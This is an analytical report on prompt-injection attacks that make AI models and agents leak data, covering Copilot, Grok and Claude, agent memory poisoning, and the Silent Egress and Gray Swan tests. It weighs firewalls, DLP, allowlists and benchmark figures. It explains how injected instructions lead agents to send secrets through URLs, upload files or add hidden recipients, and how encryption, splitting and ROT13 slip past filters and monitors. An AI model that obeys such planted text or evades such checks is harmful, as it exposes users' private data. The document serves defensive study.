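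The US National Vulnerability Database lists a score of 7.5. CVEfeed's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) reproduces the database's change history, which shows why this is higher than Microsoft's score. On 8 June, the database's analysts added an assessment identical to Microsoft's except that they recorded the attack as needing no action by the user. The scoring formula therefore multiplies the part of the score that reflects ease of attack by 0.85 instead of 0.62, which accounts for the whole difference. Microsoft's assessment fits the attack better because the victim has to click a link.

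TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* reports that Microsoft rated the flaw "10/10 critical", but neither official score supports this. The figure may come from Taler's remark that Microsoft gave the flaw its maximum severity rating, which is a label, not a score. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* errs in the other direction, rejecting the 7.5 score because the US database also shows 6.5, although the database lists both assessments.

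For EchoLeak, Microsoft instead gave the higher score, 9.3 against the US database's 7.5, partly because it judged that the effects reached beyond the vulnerable component. The database therefore gave identical assessments to an attack that needed a click and one that did not, so its scores are of little use for comparing the two.

### The Grok leak: instructions that a scanner could not read

In August 2026, the security company Adversa AI described an attack on the web version of Grok, xAI's assistant. According to its *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026), a user only had to ask Grok to summarise a web page that an attacker had prepared. Grok then sent the attacker the user's name, approximate location and subscription level, and everything the user had typed in the conversation. The demonstration used a chat about the user's health.

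The page contained the attacker's instructions in encrypted form, so a filter that scans text for suspicious requests would have found only meaningless characters. Grok decrypted the text with its code tool, and the instructions then appeared in the context window as the program's output. A filter built on a capable model could read base64, but reading strongly encrypted text requires running the decryption, and such filters classify text without running code.

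Grok sent the data out by using its browsing tool to open a web address that contained the data. Adversa AI saw no request for the user to confirm and no effective limit on where Grok could connect after reading an untrusted page.

Adversa AI argues that encryption did more than hide the instructions, because a model gives more weight to the output of its own programs than to a web page. That is plausible, but the demonstration does not establish it, because the researchers did not compare the same instructions in encrypted and plain form with the filters switched off. The company also sells a product that it says stops such attacks. Its word is not the only evidence of the leak, since Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reported on 20 August that Grok was still leaking the data.

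### Instructions that wait in an agent's memory

In all three attacks, the data leaves soon after the model reads the attacker's text. If an agent has a memory, the two events can be days apart. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) tested this in a laboratory study. It examined whether a single email could plant a false memory in an agent without the user noticing, and whether that memory would change the agent's behaviour in a later session.

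The attacker in the study gets only one attempt and no feedback, so the researchers trained a language model in advance on an imitation agent with its own inbox and memory files. The model wrote emails to the agent, and the researchers rewarded it when the agent stored the false memory without telling the user. The reward was larger if the memory went into a file that the agent loads in every session than into an archive that it might never search. After this training, the model could write an email for a new false memory in a single attempt.

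The researchers then tried 56 new cases on real agent software. An attack counted as successful only if the agent stored the false memory, its visible reply showed no sign of it, and a later answer reflected the falsehood. When the agent OpenClaw, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, checked its inbox on a schedule, 87.5 per cent of attacks succeeded, compared with 75 per cent when the user asked it to check. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 71.4 and 48.2 per cent. Five kinds of hand-written injection never succeeded against either model.

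These rates come from cases that favour the attacker. The researchers inserted each of 200 false memories directly into OpenClaw's memory, then kept the 108 that changed its behaviour. An attacker planting an arbitrary falsehood should expect to fail more often. Even among the selected cases, models sometimes stored a false memory about cybersecurity but did not act on it.

Of the existing defences, a detector that inspected each email missed 92 per cent of the attacks, and a tool that audited everything the agent did missed 93 per cent on OpenClaw and 40 per cent on Claude's agent software. The attack was much easier to expose when the user simply asked the agent to report what it had checked and what actions it had taken. On OpenClaw, this cut the attack's complete success rate from 75 to 1.8 per cent. The agent still stored the false memory in 68 per cent of cases, so the user would have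 had to read the report and remove the entry, and nobody is there to read it when the agent works unattended.

Zhang and colleagues measured changes in behaviour generally, such as bad financial or medical advice. *ZoneClaw* (October 2026) connects poisoned memory to data theft. In its experiment, a user asks an agent to read the unread mail and save anything new to memory. One message says that the company copies all outgoing mail to a certain address for audits. In a later session, the user asks the agent to email a colleague, and the agent adds the attacker's address as a hidden recipient. A monitor that checked each new memory had approved the entry because an audit rule seemed to justify it.

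The later session contains only a request from the user, an entry in the agent's own notes and an ordinary outgoing email. Anyone who checks Willison's conditions one session at a time would find no untrusted content there and conclude that the agent was safe, so the check has to include everything the agent has ever stored.

### What the cases share and what the vendors fixed

In each of these attacks, the attacker's text arrived by a route the product needed to keep open, and the data left through a feature built for a legitimate purpose. None of the attacks used malware or a stolen password.

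| Case | Where the attacker's text came from | What it could reach | How the data left | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | An email from outside | Mail, files and chats in Copilot's context | An image request through Teams | Microsoft, May 2025 |
| SearchLeak | A search query inside a link | Mail, calendar and files open to the victim | An image request through Bing | Microsoft, by 4 June 2026 |
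| Grok leak | A web page | Personal details and the conversation | A page visit by the browsing tool | None by 20 August 2026 |
| Poisoned memory | An email that the agent saved as a note | Mail the user sent later | An extra recipient | Laboratory test only |

Microsoft's repairs protected every customer at once because Copilot runs on the company's servers. After EchoLeak, according to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft began to strip images and the overlooked kind of link from content arriving from outside, and it reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications. Microsoft's SearchLeak entry does not show which of the three weaknesses the company removed. If Taler is right that the attack needed all three, removing any one would have stopped it, but the other two could still be used in a different attack. In the week of the Grok disclosure, Ars Technica also covered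 a new attack that made the enterprise version of Copilot reveal a password from a user's inbox.

xAI had known about the Grok leak since 3 June. Adversa AI writes that xAI acknowledged the report without giving a date for a fix and did not answer further messages on 4 and 10 August. The attack still worked on 19 August, and Adversa AI published its description the next day without the text needed to repeat it.

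Ars Technica compares such repairs to putting up a rail at a dangerous bend instead of banking the road. The comparison fits a classifier that looks for suspicious wording, since an attacker can try other words. It fits less well when a repair closes an outward route, because that route stays closed however the attacker phrases the instruction, though the repair protects only that route. Poisoned memory is harder to repair in this way. The emails that Zhang and colleagues generated also worked on two other agents, NanoClaw and Hermes, and on a different kind of memory store, so the weakness is not specific to one product's code. In the *ZoneClaw* experiment, the outward route was email, which the user wanted the agent to be able to send.

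## Where firewalls, filters and data-loss prevention fail, and where they work

Suppose a stranger's email makes the kitchen firm's assistant look up a customer's contract price and then request a web address with the price added to the end. The firm's older tools could block the attack at several points. A mail filter checks the email, access control governs the lookup, and a firewall or DLP tool may inspect the outgoing request.

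### Web application firewalls

A web application firewall would probably play no part in this theft, because it protects a website and the email goes to a mail server. The firewall matters more if the firm puts a chatbot on its own site, since visitors' messages then pass through it on their way to the model.

These firewalls work well against the attacks they were designed to detect. In *Protecting Web Applications using a Multimodal AI-based System* (2026), ModSecurity, a widely used firewall, detected 792 of 901 SQL injection inputs (87.9 per cent) from an automated scanner. In *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026), it detected 113 of 117 web attacks, but it also raised alarms for 15 of 75 harmless requests and 45 of 57 requests that only resembled attacks. The rules evidently respond to how a request looks, and a prompt injection in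 plain English looks like any other message.

The closest thing to a direct test on language models was commissioned by F5, which sells a web application firewall, from the testing laboratory SecureIQLab. The firewall scored an average of 92.1 per cent against common web attacks but 19 per cent against attacks on language models. The second score rose to 97 per cent when F5 added its AI Guardrails, a filter made for such attacks. F5 sells both products, so it benefits from a low score for the firewall alone. The language-model score also combines prompt injection with improper output handling, in which a model's answer contains code that harms the program receiving it. A firewall that looks for code should do better against harmful output than against a prompt injection written in ordinary language.

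McHugh and colleagues describe an attack on DeepSeek's chat website that combined prompt injection with an older exploit. The attacker asked the chatbot to decode a block of text and print the result, which was web code that read the user's login token. Because the page displayed the answer as live code, the browser ran it. A firewall checking the incoming message would have found only a string of letters and digits.

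However, web developers have long known that they can prevent the last step by converting outside text into plain characters before displaying it. The site apparently did not do this with the model's answers. McHugh and colleagues add that content security policies treat AI-generated content as trusted, but these policies don't distinguish AI-generated content from other content. A policy that forbids scripts written directly into the page would have blocked this one, whether a person or a model wrote it.

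### Mail filters and injection detectors

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. The email reads like a colleague's follow-up to a restructuring meeting, with a short list of tasks. One task concerns an employee's name and address, and a later paragraph claims that the recipient's assistant is authorised to submit these details to a compliance system. In tests, the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new employee process.

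An ordinary mail filter would find no malware in this email and none of the stock phrases of spam. A real human resources department could have written most of it. The main sign of fraud is that the compliance system belongs to someone else, and a filter could detect that only if it had a record of which systems the company uses.

Some vendors now offer filters that use a trained model to separate injections from ordinary text. OpenAI writes, without giving figures, that these filters usually miss fully developed attacks, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. *MUZZLE* (2026), which describes a system that searches for injections against web-browsing agents, supplies some independent evidence. The researchers inserted 79 injections into recorded web pages to make 817 test cases, then ran published detectors on them, including Meta's Llama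 Guard and PromptGuard. The detectors performed poorly, although each had scored close to perfect in its own makers' evaluation. Llama Guard's result is less surprising, because its main purpose is to classify harmful content. But nobody had adapted these injections to evade the detectors, as a determined attacker would.

In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) got a much better result by giving GPT-4o mini, a general-purpose model, the single task of deciding whether a web page contained an instruction to disclose, log, sign, encode or transmit a secret. It flagged all 80 pages in one family of attacks and no clean pages. When the same model worked as an agent and read the same kind of page to summarise it, it leaked the secret in 62.5 per cent of trials. A separate check can therefore catch attacks that an agent misses while doing another task. Rahman and Kim treat the perfect score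 as an upper limit, because their prompt listed the behaviours that the attacks used.

### Link checks and permissions

A link filter's list of malicious addresses may not include a domain the attacker registered last week. In SearchLeak, the link led to a genuine Microsoft site. The address that carries the stolen data may not exist until the assistant composes it, after the filter has checked the email.

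A stricter filter permits only reputable sites, but OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two reasons for not relying on one in ChatGPT. Many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a request can start at a permitted domain and end at the attacker's. Strict lists also produce frequent warnings, so people learn to click through without reading them.

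OpenAI instead compares the exact address with an index compiled by a web crawler that has no access to users' conversations. ChatGPT can fetch an address automatically if the crawler has already found it on the public web, because such an address is unlikely to contain anything private from the current conversation. Otherwise ChatGPT looks for another site or warns the user. This would stop the address with the contract price at the end, even on a reputable domain. But ChatGPT checks each address separately, so if an attacker had published a page for each letter of the alphabet, the order in which an assistant opened them could in principle spell out a secret.

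Access control would permit the price lookup, because the assistant works with the sales manager's permissions. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which the attacker also needed only the user's permissions. A researcher sent an employee what looked like a colleague's request for help, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The prompt mixed routine setup steps with instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts.

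The employee was entitled to read that file and had started the task. Anthropic's classifiers had nothing unusual to catch either, since they treat what the user types as evidence of what the user wants. The company concludes that only limits on the agent's environment work in such a case: keeping the credentials file out of its reach and blocking the outgoing request whatever its purpose. Both are access controls that restrict the agent more tightly than its user.

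### *Silent Egress*: 480 attempts to steal a secret

Once an injection has passed the mail filter and the permissions check, the remaining defense is to stop the data on its way out. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of doing this. They built an agent on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, gave it a tool for making web requests, and put a dummy secret in its context window. The user always asked for a summary of a web page.

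The software fetched the page automatically, along with any injection it contained. The researchers disguised the theft as a technical check that the agent had to complete before answering. To complete it, the agent had to send the secret to the researchers' server inside a web address. The researchers put the injection in the page's title, metadata description, body or link text, delivered the page directly or through redirects, and requested the secret whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 resulting configurations 30 times.

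The agent contacted the server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88.1 per cent. In 95 per cent of those runs, its final answer was an ordinary reply with no trace of the theft, so a filter that checked only the answer would have missed it.

The 88.1 per cent figure includes requests to the server that did not contain the secret. The agent's first request contained sensitive data in 61 per cent of all runs. Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable. When asked for the whole secret, the agent contacted the server in 238 of 240 runs, and its first request contained sensitive data in 232. When asked for pieces, it contacted the server in 185 of 240 runs, and its first request contained sensitive data in only 63.

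In 120 control runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the server. This rules out accidental contact, which was unlikely anyway because there was no reason for a harmless page to include the server's address. Lan and colleagues also treat outgoing traffic as a signal with few false alarms. In a firm, that would hold only if security staff already knew which address belonged to the attacker, because a working assistant makes many legitimate requests.

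The researchers then tested eight defensive setups against the easiest configuration for the attacker, which used an injection in the body of a page, direct delivery and a whole secret. The table shows the results of 30 runs per setup.

| Defence | What it did | Agent attempted a request | Request got out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 100% | 100% |
| Security policy | Told the model never to follow instructions from web content | 66.7% | 66.7% |
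| Tags | Marked web content as untrusted data | 100% | 100% |
| Policy and tags | Both of the above | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | Blocked every domain except four | 100% | 0% |
| "Redirect detection" | Blocked numeric addresses, suspicious domain endings and words such as "collect" | 83.3% | 0% |
| Keyword filter | Blocked addresses containing words such as "secret" or "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
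| Entropy filter | Blocked values that looked random | 0% | 0% |
| All combined | | 0% | 0% |

The policy and tags are text given to the model, and more than half of the attacks succeeded even with both. Combining them stopped three more attacks out of 30 than the policy alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The allowlist operated outside the model and blocked the agent's attempt to send the secret in all 30 runs. The test was easy because the attacker's domain was obviously not on the list, but blocking did not depend on the model detecting the attack.

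### How splitting a secret defeats a content filter

Passwords and the keys that programs use to identify themselves often look random, so some DLP tools search for randomness. The usual measure is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the string taken up by each distinct character. A string of n characters has the highest entropy when no character repeats, so that every share is 1/n and H = log₂ n. A four-character fragment can therefore have at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of entropy. The filter in *Silent Egress* blocked only values above 4 bits, so no such fragment could trigger it. It also ignored any value of ten characters or fewer.

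The attacker doesn't need to use fragments as small as four characters. A 16-character value cannot exceed the threshold either, since its entropy is at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits per character, so an attacker could send a random 32-character key past the filter in two requests. A hexadecimal key would not even need splitting, because hexadecimal has only 16 symbols and the key's entropy never exceeds 4 bits per character, however long it is.

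The paper's own example would also have passed whole. The key `SECRET_API_KEY_12345` has 20 characters. Fourteen of them appear once, while the letter E and the underscore each appear three times. The entropy is

14 × (1/20) × log₂ 20 + 2 × (3/20) × log₂ (20/3) ≈ 3.85 bits

The sentence "we will drop the cheapest ovens in march" has an entropy of 3.87 bits per character. Entropy measures how varied the characters are, which has little to do with whether the text is confidential.

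The keyword filter would catch this key if it were sent whole, because it contains the word "secret", but would miss the paper's example fragments `SECR`, `ET_A`, `PI_K` and `EY_1`. A real key seldom contains a word like "secret", so even a whole one would pass this filter unless the rest of the address contained a listed word. To catch fragments, a tool has to compare several requests from the same session. Lan and colleagues recommend this, along with limiting the number of requests and tracking which data came from an untrusted page.

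### Weaknesses in the *Silent Egress* results

The arithmetic does not depend on the experiment's results, but some of the paper's measurements are inconsistent. Lan and colleagues define Leak@k as the share of runs in which at least one of the first k requests contains sensitive data. Leak@3 cannot be lower than Leak@1, because it includes every run counted by Leak@1. For split secrets, however, they report 26.3 per cent for Leak@1 and 15.8 per cent for Leak@3. At least one figure must be wrong or must not follow the definition.

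This affects one of the paper's main claims. Leak@1 fell from 96.7 per cent for whole secrets to 26.3 per cent for fragmented ones, which the paper presents as a gain in stealth. But the paper's definition counts a fragment as sensitive data, so most of the first requests may have contained no part of the secret. That would mean the attack was failing rather than avoiding detection. The paper defines a measure of how often every fragment arrived, which would help to show which explanation is right, but reports no value for it.

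The entropy filter's perfect score is not evidence that it works, because the filter had nothing to block. The agent attempted a request in all 30 runs without defences, in 7 with the keyword filter, and in none with the entropy filter. A filter on outgoing requests acts only after the agent has written one, so it cannot explain why the agent wrote none. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking values when monitoring is active, but their description of the filter includes nothing that would reveal it to the model. Perhaps the software counted attempts differently, or some other part of the setup changed.

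For the keyword filter, the researchers suggest that the model sometimes encoded the secret. An encoded secret would have passed the filter and reached the server, but no requests reached it. The "redirect detection" result is also weaker than its name implies, because the test involved no redirects. The filter's blocklist included "collect", a word that appears in the paper's examples of the attack address. The claim that splitting a secret evades simple DLP rests on sound reasoning, but the researchers did not test any filter against split secrets.

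The 88.1 per cent figure is a poor estimate of the risk in a commercial assistant. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their setup favoured the attacker, since the model was small, its instructions were minimal, and the secret was already in its context. They argue, however, that more capable models might do worse because they follow instructions better. Rahman and Kim tested the same Qwen model with a rule against sending the secret to unapproved addresses. It leaked the secret in 10 per cent of trials when the injections were plainly worded, and in 62.5 per cent when they presented the secret as a routine technical field. GPT-4o leaked it in none of the plainly worded trials and 40 per cent of the others. The ChatGPT product resisted all 48 valid attempts, but the researchers could not determine why.

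Rahman and Kim also ran a cleaner test of content inspection. They built a filter that searched requests for the exact secret and blocked any that carried it to an unapproved server, much as exact data matching does in a DLP product. They injected instructions for GPT-4o to disguise the secret, for example by reversing it. Across six forms of the attack, the secret leaked in 56.7 per cent of trials without the filter and 50 per cent with it. An improved filter that undid the disguises before checking cut the leaks to zero. But when they used a cipher that the improved filter was not built to decode, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, the secret leaked in all 20 trials.

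### DLP products adapted to AI prompts

Vendors have begun to apply DLP inside the assistant as well as at the edge of the network. *Purview Launches New DLP Policy to Control Copilot Prompts* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) reports that in November 2025 Microsoft was rolling out a preview of a policy that checks what people type into Copilot. It uses the same pattern definitions as Purview's older rules, such as those for passport and credit card numbers. Microsoft says the policy checks the user's text before Copilot processes it. If the policy finds a match, it can stop Copilot from answering with company data or web results. A related policy lets Copilot proceed but blocks external web searches when the prompt contains sensitive data.

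These policies suit cases where an employee pastes a customer's card number into a question. They are poorly suited to injections because they check the user's prompt, which is harmless. The sales manager types "summarise my mail", while the malicious instructions are in an email and the price is in a contract file. An earlier Purview policy is more relevant because it blocks Copilot's access to certain labelled files, and an injection cannot steal data that never enters the context window. That protection depends on Copilot enforcing the label, which it has failed to do at least once.

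A firm may also have less protection than it thinks. Microsoft's default policy for Copilot starts in simulation mode, which logs matches but blocks nothing until an administrator changes the setting.

Independent evidence about such products is scarce. SecureIQLab's test of F5's AI Guardrails is the most detailed, but F5 commissioned it. The product blocked 19,356 of 19,679 hostile inputs and let 323 through, and an attacker who can keep sending email needs only one. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* sets out 32 scenarios for tests that no vendor commissions, including checks on retrieved material. Results from such tests would be more useful to a buyer than another score announced by a vendor. SecurityBrief UK reports that a paper from NSS Labs, another testing company, argued that many corporate AI systems fail basic adversarial tests. F5, Microsoft and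 Amazon's cloud business, AWS, supported the paper, and all three sell AI security products.

### What remains in the logs

Logging might help a firm discover a theft, but it does not prevent one. A log of conversations would be of little use against the *Silent Egress* attack, because the user asked for a summary and usually received one. A log of tool calls and web requests would contain the stolen data, or pieces of it, but someone would still have to recognise a four-character fragment among the routine technical data that programs send.

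Anthropic reports the same difficulty with its own products. When a malicious tool result makes an agent send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised request. The company therefore prefers to inspect tool results before the model reads them, even though this adds delay and misses some attacks.

Strong isolation can make monitoring harder. Many firms run endpoint detection software, which watches the programs on employees' computers for suspicious behaviour. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that limits which files the code can reach. The virtual machine also stops the detection software from monitoring activity inside it. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

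### Blocking the way out

The allowlist performed best of the defences in *Silent Egress*, and Scarfone and Hoffman were already recommending it in 2009. It checks only the destination, so rewording the injection, encoding the secret or splitting it makes no difference. Rahman and Kim count the success rate of attacks against it as zero by construction, provided that every permitted destination is safe. However, an allowlist also blocks legitimate requests to other sites. The kitchen firm could easily accept this for an assistant that searches its price files, but not for one that has to research new suppliers.

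OpenAI offers the same trade-off in ChatGPT through an optional setting for people who handle sensitive data, described in *Lockdown Mode*. With the setting on, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that this keeps live browsing requests from leaving OpenAI's network. The setting also disables agent mode and deep research, and stops ChatGPT from fetching images from the web. An injection in a stored page or an uploaded file can still distort an answer. In employer-managed workspaces, connected apps may stay on, and OpenAI warns that data could leave through them.

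A domain on an allowlist may do more than the person who listed it intended, as EchoLeak and SearchLeak showed with Teams and Bing. In October 2025, Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* described a case in which the domain belonged to the agent's own maker. By default, Claude's tool for running code could contact only a few domains, most of them for installing software, but one was Anthropic's API, which accepts file uploads. An injected document could make Claude upload the user's data with the attacker's API key, which placed the files in the attacker's account. Anthropic closed the vulnerability report as out of scope within an hour but reversed that decision five days later.

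Less than three months after the first report, the security company PromptArmor used the same route against Claude Cowork (Willison, 2026, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*). The filter on outgoing traffic checked the destination, found Anthropic's domain on its allowlist and let the files through. Anthropic now regards an allowlist as a "capability grant", because allowing a domain also allows every function anyone can reach through it.

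Anthropic fixed this with another conventional tool, a proxy that intercepts and reads traffic to its interface. The proxy passes only requests that carry the access token issued for the current session, so a request with an attacker's key fails. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers cannot tell Cowork's requests apart from those of any other customer. A firm could similarly restrict a file-sharing service by allowing uploads only to its own account. Email is harder to restrict this way because the kitchen firm wants its assistant to answer customers who have never written before.

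## How often prompt injection succeeds, in tests and in real attacks

The kitchen firm wants its assistant to answer strangers' email, so some hostile instructions may reach the model. Published estimates of how often a model follows such instructions range from zero to 100 per cent. Much of this range comes from testers counting different things, so the same model can have both a low figure and a high one.

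### What a success rate counts

To test an agent, researchers build scenarios. Each has a task, such as summarising the inbox, a set of tools, and a harmful action that the attacker wants, such as forwarding a contract. An attempt is one run of the agent with an injection in place, and it succeeds if the agent takes the harmful action. Some testers report the share of all attempts that succeed, which is a guide to the risk from one hostile email. Others report the share of scenarios in which at least one of k attempts succeeds, which is closer to the risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

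The rate also depends on the attacker's method. Some testers reuse a fixed set of existing attacks, often written against other models. This makes it easy to compare models, but developers can train on similar attacks until every new model scores well. An adaptive attacker instead adjusts the attack based on the target's responses. Testers must also choose whether to run the model alone or with the safeguards of a finished product, such as a filter on incoming text.

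### Repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the result of one attempt has no bearing on the next. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is then

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Here 1 − p is the chance that a single attempt fails, and (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k attempts fail. An attack that works 1 per cent of the time would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

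Real results can differ greatly from this formula's predictions. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model, while it operated a computer through the graphical interface. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time on one attempt and 78.6 per cent within 200. The formula predicts a success rate above 78.6 per cent by the eighth attempt and near-certain success by the 200th.

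This is probably because some scenarios resisted every attack. The percentage matches 11 of 14 scenarios, and Anthropic's later tests of this kind used 14, so the attacker probably failed in three. With safeguards on, the rate within 200 attempts fell to 57.1 per cent, which matches 8 of 14.

An average can hide such differences. Suppose attacks never succeed in one scenario and succeed on 35.6 per cent of attempts in another. The average is 17.8 per cent, but an attacker with 200 attempts at each will breach one of the two, or 50 per cent. If attempts within each scenario are independent, the formula gives the highest rate possible for a given average, and any variation between scenarios makes the actual rate lower. An attacker who learns from failures can raise the rate again. A firm therefore can't use a vendor's single-attempt figure to calculate the risk from a month of hostile email.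 It also can't know whether its own use resembles the three scenarios that withstood the attacks or the eleven that did not.

### Claude Opus 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, includes results from a prompt injection benchmark. Gray Swan, a security-testing company, built the benchmark with British and American government institutes and several model developers. Contestants wrote injections for 28 scenarios in which an agent might leak private data, destroy files, compromise a system or make an unwanted payment. The testers kept 1,130 attacks that worked well across several models.

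Without added safeguards, prompt injection succeeded against Opus 5 on a single attempt in 0.2 per cent of cases and within 15 attempts in 2.0 per cent. For its predecessor, Opus 4.8, the rates were 0.5 and 5.5 per cent. The attacks came from a fixed collection, so the 15-attempt rates do not measure how often a person who studies Opus 5 and adjusts each message would succeed.

Anthropic also ran tests with attackers who refine their methods. The table shows the results for Opus 5 when it writes out its reasoning before acting.

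| Task | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Scenarios breached, no safeguards | Scenarios breached, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The programming and computer tests have almost the same success rate per attempt but very different shares of breached scenarios. In the computer test, about 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54 per cent) succeeded. These were all in one scenario, where the success rate was therefore 7 or 8 per cent. In the programming test, about 45 successes were spread over 13 scenarios, which is still fewer than the 27 or so that the formula would predict.

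The programming tests used Shade, an automated attack tool from Gray Swan that had refined its attacks on the same 40 scenarios against earlier models. A real attacker would know less about the tasks, but a determined one could do more to refine attacks against Opus 5.

No Anthropic model did best on every test. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in only 9 of the 129 browsing scenarios without safeguards, fewer than for Opus 5, but its attack success rate on the Gray Swan benchmark was 5.9 per cent within 15 attempts. Claude Mythos 5 had a rate of 2.6 per cent on that benchmark, but attacks on it succeeded in 71 browsing scenarios. The most useful results for a buyer are therefore those from the test closest to the intended use, and small gaps are weak evidence of a real difference. For example, Mythos 5 failed 8 programming scenarios without an extra filter on incoming text and 11 with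 it. A filter is unlikely to help the attacker, so the increase was probably due to chance.

### What no successes in 129 scenarios rules out

The Decoder reported the browsing result under a headline suggesting that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection in browsers. The count of zero breached scenarios applies only with auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards. It combines a filter that inspects tool results before the model acts on them with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Without these safeguards, attackers breached 11 scenarios, or 15 when the model did not reason first.

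Anthropic ran the test in Claude Cowork, which always uses the filter but lets users work without auto mode. Anthropic's comparison did not include the filter alone, so the published figures do not give the risk for those users. That risk presumably lies between the two results.

Even with auto mode on, a result of zero leaves some uncertainty. Let q be the true share of such scenarios that an attacker could breach within ten attempts. If the scenarios are independent, the chance of seeing no breaches in 129 is (1 − q)^129. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the largest q that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence:

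q = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 0.023

The true rate could thus be as high as 2.3 per cent. This limit is based on the 129 scenarios rather than Anthropic's 1,290 attempts, because ten attempts on the same page and task are not independent. Counting every attempt separately would lower the limit to 0.23 per cent. If many of the scenarios resemble one another, they are not fully independent either, and the limit rises above 2.3 per cent.

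The calculation also covers only attacks like those in the test, and an attacker might invent another kind. Still, 2.3 per cent is an upper limit, not an estimate. The safeguards cut the number of scenarios that Mythos 5 failed from 71 to none, too large a drop to be plausibly due to chance.

Earlier Anthropic system cards included results from a live bug bounty, in which outsiders attacked the newest model for rewards. Anthropic was still setting up the Opus 5 bounty when it published that model's card, so the card's figures lack that check. Opus 5 is also no longer the newest model. In September, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on the Gray Swan benchmark, and by November Mowshowitz (2026) was reviewing the next generation's system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

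### GPT-6 Astra and the trouble with comparing companies

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that prompt injection attacks on Gray Swan's benchmark had an 8.5 per cent success rate against the model within 15 attempts. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, was 27.0 per cent.

Astra's 8.5 per cent and Opus 5's 2.0 per cent are not directly comparable. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from two rounds of the competition, while Anthropic used 1,130 from the first. OpenAI also tested Astra with safeguards enabled, whereas Anthropic tested Opus 5 without extra safeguards. Both companies reported a figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was 27.0 per cent in OpenAI's test and 20.0 per cent in Anthropic's, so OpenAI's attacks were probably harder to resist. If Astra's rate fell by the same proportion on Anthropic's set, it would be about 6.3 per cent, roughly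 three times Opus 5's. That estimate relies on one shared model, which may not have been set up the same way in both tests.

OpenAI's internal results look better. Indirect injections succeeded in 3.77 per cent of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21 per cent against Astra. But the attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses in training, so the result is good evidence that the training worked against that attacker. Gray Swan's collection, which people outside the company wrote, is a better guide to how the model handles unfamiliar attacks. OpenAI reports the internal result as an average over attempts and doesn't say how many scenarios had at least one successful attack, so the remaining failures might be scattered or concentrated in a few tasks.

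Astra resisted 99.99 per cent of direct attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) noted a similar pattern in the previous generation, which rarely failed against direct attacks but failed more often when the attack came through tools or outside content. The kitchen firm is mostly exposed to this second kind of attack, which is harder to resist.

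Comparisons that include Google's models also have problems. Anthropic's chart of Gray Swan results includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, but with a warning that its score is not comparable because competitors had written some of the attacks against that model. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a leaderboard page with results from May 2026, lists success rates for three models that are now old: 10.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, 27.2 per cent for GPT-5.3-Codex and 29.6 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

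Tests also become less useful once models score near the maximum. Anthropic has retired an earlier Gray Swan benchmark on which its models had done so for several releases, and OpenAI has dropped two of its own tests for the same reason. A near-perfect score on an old benchmark may therefore reflect the benchmark's age more than the model's resistance to prompt injection.

### Attackers who adapt to a defence

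In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences, including spotlighting. The designers had reported attack success rates close to zero for most of them. For each defence, the researchers generated candidate injections, tested them, scored the results, and used the best candidates to produce the next batch. These attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve.

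The designers' figures may have been accurate for the attacks they tried. Anthropic cites this study as a reason for using adaptive tests. But the 90 per cent figure is a poor estimate for a current product, because many of the defences were research prototypes and the attackers could try again as often as their computing budget allowed. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually do not know how their target is set up, and that each failed attempt increases the risk of detection.

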